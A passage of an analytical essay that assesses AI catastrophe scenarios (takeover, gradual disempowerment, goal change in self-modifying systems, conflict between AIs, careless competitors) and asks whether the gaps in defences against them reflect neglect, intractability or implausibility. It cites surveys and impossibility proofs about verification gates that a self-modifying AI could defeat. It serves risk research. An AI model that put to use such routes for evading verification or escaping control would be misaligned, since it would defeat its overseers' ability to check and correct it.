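People disagree about how well the survey's results reflect expert opinion. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views, given them essays urging more work on human takeovers, and then presented their answers as agreement among leaders. The critic guessed that this cluster represents about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. A defender of the survey replied that attendees' votes soon decided which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them. The critic also thought the question was confusing, since some respondents may have asked for more of everything. The results are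 decent evidence about one influential community but weak evidence about experts in general.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a broader group of 272 experts from many countries, including company staff, academics and government officials. When asked which three risks worried them most over the five years to 2030, 23.5 percent included the centralisation of power, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8 percent. However, the survey defined centralised power to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so some respondents may have been thinking of rich companies rather than coups.

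The same survey included AI welfare, but respondents disagreed about whether the question meant harm to AI systems or harm to people, so Saeri and colleagues left welfare out of their main charts of who is vulnerable and who is responsible. A subject that experts do not yet interpret consistently is probably underdeveloped, but it is hard to tell from their answers whether they think it deserves more work.

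### What happened when people tried

Some neglected problems have seen quick progress once researchers worked on them. Shen and colleagues reported in 2026 that teams of agents could behave less ethically than single agents, and by the end of that year Srinivasan and colleagues had found an arrangement that removed much of the difference. It is also good evidence of neglect when a promising idea goes untested for years. Surrogate goals went untested in language models for years after 2017, but fine-tuning worked fairly well when researchers first tried it.

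Anthropic's first precautions for its models' welfare also came quickly, but they took few resources and didn't depend on knowing whether a model could suffer. According to 80,000 Hours, that question may depend on problems in the philosophy of mind that remain unsettled after decades of work.

Research on gradual disempowerment has yielded less. Nearly two years after Kulveit and colleagues described the problem, researchers have produced measurements, project lists and a mathematical objective for AI, but no concrete plan. The test is hard to apply to power concentration because, according to 80,000 Hours, nobody yet knows what works "because so few people have tried anything".

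A shortage of researchers can also reflect a considered judgement, which may be wrong, rather than neglect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years on the theory of how powerful agents behave, then moved away from it because, as Delaney and colleagues report, the institute had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. Google DeepMind leaves honest mistakes out of its plan because it expects ordinary safety engineering to handle them. 80,000 Hours ranks power concentration among the world's most pressing problems but advises most people to bear it in mind rather than work on it directly, partly because badly executed plans could backfire.

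### Where neglect fits

| Failure story | Does neglect fit? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Partly | Few people and poor incentives, but early work has not led to a plan |
| Harm from groups of individually aligned systems | Yes, though less than in 2024 | Experts rate the research highly, and early attempts have made progress |
| Power seized or locked in with obedient AI | Partly | Few people and much concern, but many of the proposed remedies are political |
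| A capability jump or a change of goals in systems far beyond human ability | Mostly not | Specialists worked on it for years, and some gave up |
| Severe honest error | Mostly not | Customers want reliable systems, and developers rely on existing engineering |
| Destructive conflict between AI systems | Yes | A promising technique went untested for years |
| Mistreated digital minds | Partly | Very little research and a motive not to look, but the underlying question is very hard |
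| A competitor who uses no safety technique | No | Developers discuss the problem openly but cannot solve it alone |

The verdict on conflict between AI systems is the most certain, even though none of the surveys covered it in enough detail to show how important experts think it is. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on surrogate goals, had only about five research staff in the 2025 headcount. A few more people could test surrogate goals in current models and against opponents who choose which threat to make.

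Companies have strong reasons to fix an AI's honest mistakes when customers notice them, but much weaker reasons to catch a subtle error in an AI-written safety assessment that would let them release a product. Neglect is therefore more plausible for errors of this kind than for honest mistakes in general.

More researchers could help with parts of the three mixed cases by developing better audits for secret loyalties, better measures of lost influence, and ways to study a model's welfare that don't rely on what it reports. But they could not make a government submit to an audit or a company keep its staff. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey by Saeri and colleagues, similarly concludes that guardrails on AI models alone may not be enough to address competition between companies or countries and the replacement of human labour, and that such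 problems may also call for competition policy, labour protections and new forms of governance.

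## Testing whether a gap is intractable or the story implausible

Extra researchers and money help only if the problem can be solved and the disaster could happen. If neglect doesn't explain a gap, the problem may be intractable, or the story may be too unlikely to justify a defence.

"Intractable" can mean that no technique could ever prevent the disaster, that no technique could prevent it without supporting laws or agreements, or that nobody has found a technique yet. Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Only a proof that no technique could ever work would be a reason to stop looking for one.

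### A rival who declines the technique

The clearest example of a disaster that no alignment technique could prevent by itself is one caused by a careless competitor. A technique affects only the systems that developers use it on. If one company aligns its models perfectly and a rival skips the work, the rival's model is no less dangerous.

Reducing the safety tax would partly help. Suppose ten developers can build a dangerous system, and each one that skips the safety technique has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If all ten skip it, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. If a version with a lower tax persuades nine of them to adopt it, the chance falls to 10 percent. But the last developer may be the hardest to persuade. It might decline the technique even if there were no tax, because it doubts the danger or wants a model that never refuses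 an order.

Good practice could also spread through competition. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies publish safety methods for others to adopt and attract staff by behaving responsibly. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This probably works best among companies that want the same engineers and customers. A military laboratory would have much less reason to change. Amodei also admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

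Aligned AI might protect people from a rival's system, for example by repairing software flaws before that system could exploit them. Amodei expects AI to be among the best defences against other, carelessly built AI. But careful developers would have to stay far enough ahead, and somebody would have to authorise their systems to defend everyone else, neither of which an alignment technique can ensure.

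The remaining remedies are political. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments might enforce a halt partly through controls on specialised chips. The agenda acknowledges that this would be hard to implement and would not be a complete strategy. *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical analysis by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne of how humanity might survive AI, explains much of the difficulty. Each developer could gain enormously from winning the race while everybody shares the risk, and if one stops, its rivals carry on.

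### What a six-week delay achieves

A recent delay at Anthropic is a small test of how much one company can do. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow capabilities growth so that prevention could keep up. In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. In the announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12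 months ahead of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic did not stop its other research and development, which probably explains part of the difference between six weeks and three days.

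The group expects more from waiting periods, during which a company must not use a new, significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day period, and Amodei suggests that legislation might start with 60 to 90 days.

| Waiting period | Median delay before AI can do all AI research | Median delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up while AI rapidly accelerates its own development | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
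| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians come from wide ranges. The six-week delay could still be useful even if the rest of the field hardly slows, since better security and alignment could make Anthropic's own model safer. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But the competitor story depends on how much the delay restrains everyone else, and the estimate of that effect is discouraging.

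Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. But Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Both want governments to set limits that bind every company, because one developer's restraint is not enough.

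### The case that alignment cannot be solved

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) makes the much broader argument that alignment has no clear definition, that nobody could guarantee it even if it had one, and that achieving it would not keep society safe.

Alignment is hard to define because people's values conflict and change, and AI may help change them. Judging a system by its results doesn't solve this. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. The AI's developers would probably have been delighted. If transformers later contributed to a disaster, anyone judging by results would have to call the same invention misaligned.

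Großmann's argument matters less for a sudden takeover than for slower disasters such as gradual disempowerment and the lock-in of values. A developer doesn't need a full theory of human values to know that its model should not seize power. Cappelen and colleagues point out that survival requires only that AI systems have no interest in destroying humanity, not that they be moral saints. But if AI gradually alters what people want, a developer cannot use those altered wishes to decide whether the change was good.

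Großmann's claim that alignment is "not solvable" means that nobody can guarantee it in every situation an open-ended system might meet. The evidence includes proofs that checking programs and neural networks can be extremely hard, failures of monitoring, and the overlap between useful and harmful knowledge. For example, a model that recognises an unknown flaw in a security library might avoid the flawed function while writing a legitimate program, and its odd workaround could reveal the flaw to an attacker.

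Großmann accepts that the proofs concern the worst case and that developers can solve narrow alignment problems. People fly in aircraft without a guarantee covering every situation, so a technique can be useful without one. Großmann replies that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion. This objection is strong when one failure could be catastrophic or spread to other systems, but when each failure does limited damage, developers may be able to find and correct the causes.

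The argument that alignment is insufficient uses the same reasoning as the single-system test. Großmann cites research on predictive policing in which a program sends more police to an area, the police observe more crime there, and the program sends still more. This can happen even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. In another of Großmann's examples, a small hacking group gives up on an unfamiliar target until an AI explains the software and interprets some logs. Each answer is permissible, but together they make the attack possible.

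Großmann concludes that developers have to establish alignment again at every level, from the single model to the group and then to society. That is a good reason to doubt that a technique for single models could prevent gradual disempowerment or harm from groups, but techniques could still work at higher levels. For example, Srinivasan and colleagues improved the behaviour of whole teams by putting one agent in charge of safety. Großmann also acknowledges that none of the cited experiments on groups first showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

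### What the proofs assume

A mathematical proof could settle whether a gap is intractable, but only if its assumptions match the failure story. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI that proposes changes to itself and an automatic gate, such as a set of tests or another AI model, that accepts or rejects them. Ideally the gate would be sound, never accepting a change that fails to improve the system, and complete, never rejecting a change that does improve it.

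Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can be both for every possible change, if it must always reach a decision. Suppose that such a gate exists and that the current program scores 0. Someone can then write a new program that works out what the gate will decide about it and does the opposite:

- If the gate accepts the new program, the program outputs 0. It is no better than the old one, so the gate is not sound.
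- If the gate rejects the new program, the program outputs 1. It is a genuine improvement, so the gate is not complete.

Either way the gate fails, so no such gate exists. Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help if it still has to be right at least two-thirds of the time. Hiding the gate's code would make it harder for a system to find a change that defeats the gate, but such a change would still exist. The main proofs are machine-checked in Lean.

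The result concerns systems that modify themselves, so it is relevant to the story of goals that change after training. But a developer who fears a catastrophe mainly needs the gate to be sound, and even a gate that rejects every change is sound. A more useful gate could require a proof that each change is an improvement, though it would miss infinitely many real improvements. Moser and colleagues also show that a gate can be both sound and complete if it tests a limited number of proposals within a time limit and judges them only by their scores on that test. The trick in the proof then fails because the new program would run out of time while working out the gate's decision. The theorem also doesn't cover a gate that consults people.

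Time limits create a different problem. Suppose a program can do ten tasks correctly but takes too long on all of them, so it scores 0 on a timed test. Each update makes one task fast enough to count but makes the program fail at another. The gate accepts every update because each one raises the score. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the program can do correctly has fallen from 10 to 5. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

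The theorem therefore does not imply that disaster is inevitable. A careful company can reject changes it cannot verify, but it will lose some real improvements and may fall behind a rival that accepts them.

Other proofs have similar limits. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that runs a second program and harms people once the second one finishes. A perfect harm detector would have to determine whether the second program ever finishes, and Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that no general method can do this. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can determine for every system whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers could avoid such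 problems by building only systems that are certain to finish. Gumbau Mezquita answers that this would help to verify a fixed system, but not its next version.

| Proof | What it rules out | What it assumes | Does this match the story? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moser and colleagues | An automatic gate that accepts all genuine improvements and nothing else | Changes can run for any length of time and depend on the gate's decision | Partly. A capable AI might predict the gate, but developers can set time limits and reject good changes |
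| Alfonseca and colleagues | A detector that always knows whether a program will harm people | The AI can run any program on any input, and the detector may never be wrong | Poorly. A cautious detector could block whatever it cannot clear, at some cost in usefulness |
| Gumbau Mezquita | An algorithm that predicts for every system whether safety will survive the next change | Systems can modify themselves without limit | Partly. Developers could restrict changes or check again after each one, though checking may be very slow |

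None of these proofs rules out a technique that makes a disaster very unlikely. For systems far beyond human ability, the gap is still better described as unsolved than as impossible to close.

### Whether a gap reflects a weak story

Researchers don't build defences against every disaster someone can imagine. A story may have gone years without a good defence because knowledgeable people considered it and found it unconvincing.

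One reason to find many stories unconvincing is that they assume AI will transform society much faster than people normally allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how quickly people and organisations change will limit the pace of this transformation more than AI's capabilities will. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. Similar delays could interrupt a catastrophe. Before AI could run an army or a tax office, officials would have to buy it, test it and change their procedures, which would give courts and newspapers time to object. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier described AI as a "normal" technology, a category in which they included even electricity and the internet, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

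This is a good argument against stories in which institutions collapse overnight. It is weaker against dangers that bypass institutions, such as a terrorist with a stolen model, and where organisations face little outside regulation, as AI companies do when they automate their own research. Kapoor and colleagues take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously, think that institutions need major reform, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence, so they don't use the argument to dismiss catastrophic risk. Their view implies that alignment should be one defence among many, which would leave some gaps in alignment research for other people to fill.

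Sceptics can also point to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. When asked to name their biggest worry about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. On a separate question, 87 percent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

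The 3 percent figure shows that existential risk is rarely a researcher's main worry, but not how likely researchers think it is. Somebody could put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The answers about jobs (7.1 percent), alignment and control (4.0 percent), and the concentration of power (3.9 percent) also overlap with the failure stories. The response rate was 7.6 percent, and the researchers answered in June and July 2024, long before AI systems could do a day's skilled work alone or solve famous problems in mathematics. The survey is decent evidence that most researchers were not preoccupied with extinction in 2024, but weak evidence about whether any particular story is plausible.

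### Long chains and many chains

A more general objection is that catastrophes need many things to go wrong in sequence. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 70 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is

0.7^10 ≈ 0.028

or about 3 percent. A vivid account can hide this, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable.

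However, the result depends heavily on the chance assigned to each step. Steps that look doubtful separately may become likely once the earlier ones have happened. For example, a company that has already replaced most of its staff with AI will probably let AI make more of its decisions. If each of the ten steps has a 95 percent chance given the ones before it, the whole story has about a 60 percent chance. The number of steps is also weak evidence that a story is implausible, because splitting one step into two shouldn't change the total.

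There is also more than one way for things to go wrong. If all eleven failure stories had a 2.8 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one coming true would be

1 − (1 − 0.028)^11 ≈ 0.27

or 27 percent. The stories are not really independent, since most of them require very capable AI. If all eleven shared their first five steps, the total would fall to about 15 percent. That is still about five times the chance of any one story. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how someone could reasonably doubt every story on the list and still expect a substantial risk overall.

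### Which step fails

Cappelen and colleagues ask instead how humanity might survive, and they describe four ways. Scientific barriers could prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful. Humanity could ban the research. Powerful AI could have goals that give it no reason to destroy people. Finally, people could reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such a reason. In this account, the four ways are layers of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all of them fail.

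| Chance that each layer works if the earlier ones have failed | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 10% | About 66% |

Survival now looks like the claim that needs defending, given the arithmetic of long chains. Anyone who thinks the risk is negligible has to be very confident in at least one layer, or fairly confident in several. Cappelen and colleagues add that protection has to last for thousands of years, during which small risks accumulate. For example, a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year would mean a 63 percent chance of destruction over a thousand years.

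A sceptic can fairly object that this framework makes destruction the default. Someone who believes slow institutions would also protect people could add a fifth layer. If that layer had a 50 percent chance of working, the middle figure in the table would fall from 6.25 to about 3 percent. The four layers also suit some stories better than others. An obedient AI controlled by a dictator might get past the goals and detection layers because it would have no destructive goal of its own.

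Even so, Cappelen and colleagues are right that scepticism needs details, because "this is too speculative" applies equally to stories of disaster and of survival. Anyone who rejects a failure story should say which step would fail and why, assuming the earlier steps had happened, so that other people can check the reason.

### Telling the two explanations apart

Four questions help to separate an intractable problem from an implausible story:

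1. If somebody published a perfect technique tomorrow and every willing developer used it, could the disaster still happen? If so, no technique alone can prevent it.
2. If somebody claims that no technique could ever work, does the argument demand more than safety requires, such as a detector that is never wrong?
3. If somebody calls the story implausible, which step do they expect to fail?
4. What evidence would change their mind?

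The standard for the last question comes from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which treats safety claims as conjectures that must survive severe tests rather than as summaries of past successes. It seems fair to apply the same standard to claims that a disaster won't happen. Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet.

Even a perfect technique would not prevent the careless competitor story, because a developer unwilling to use it could still cause the disaster. This conclusion assumes only that one capable developer declines, not anything as demanding as a detector that is never wrong. Amodei's description of the race suggests that careless developers could catch up within months, which weakens the objection that they will remain too far behind to matter. Objecting instead that a careless developer's system would be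 harmless would require rejecting several other failure stories too, including deceptive takeover and misuse. The story would become less plausible if careful developers rapidly widened their lead, or if governments reached an international agreement they could enforce. For now, intractability explains this gap much better than implausibility.

The answers are different for destructive conflict between AI systems. If every AI had a surrogate goal that its rivals recognised, most threats would do far less harm, so a technique could in principle prevent much of the danger. A sceptic can also doubt that very capable systems would lock themselves into incompatible demands. Researchers could test this by letting capable models bargain with one another and make binding commitments. If the models repeatedly locked themselves into such demands, the sceptic would have to reconsider. Until then, a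 weak defence against this story is more likely to reflect neglect, or reasonable doubt about the story, than an unsolvable problem.
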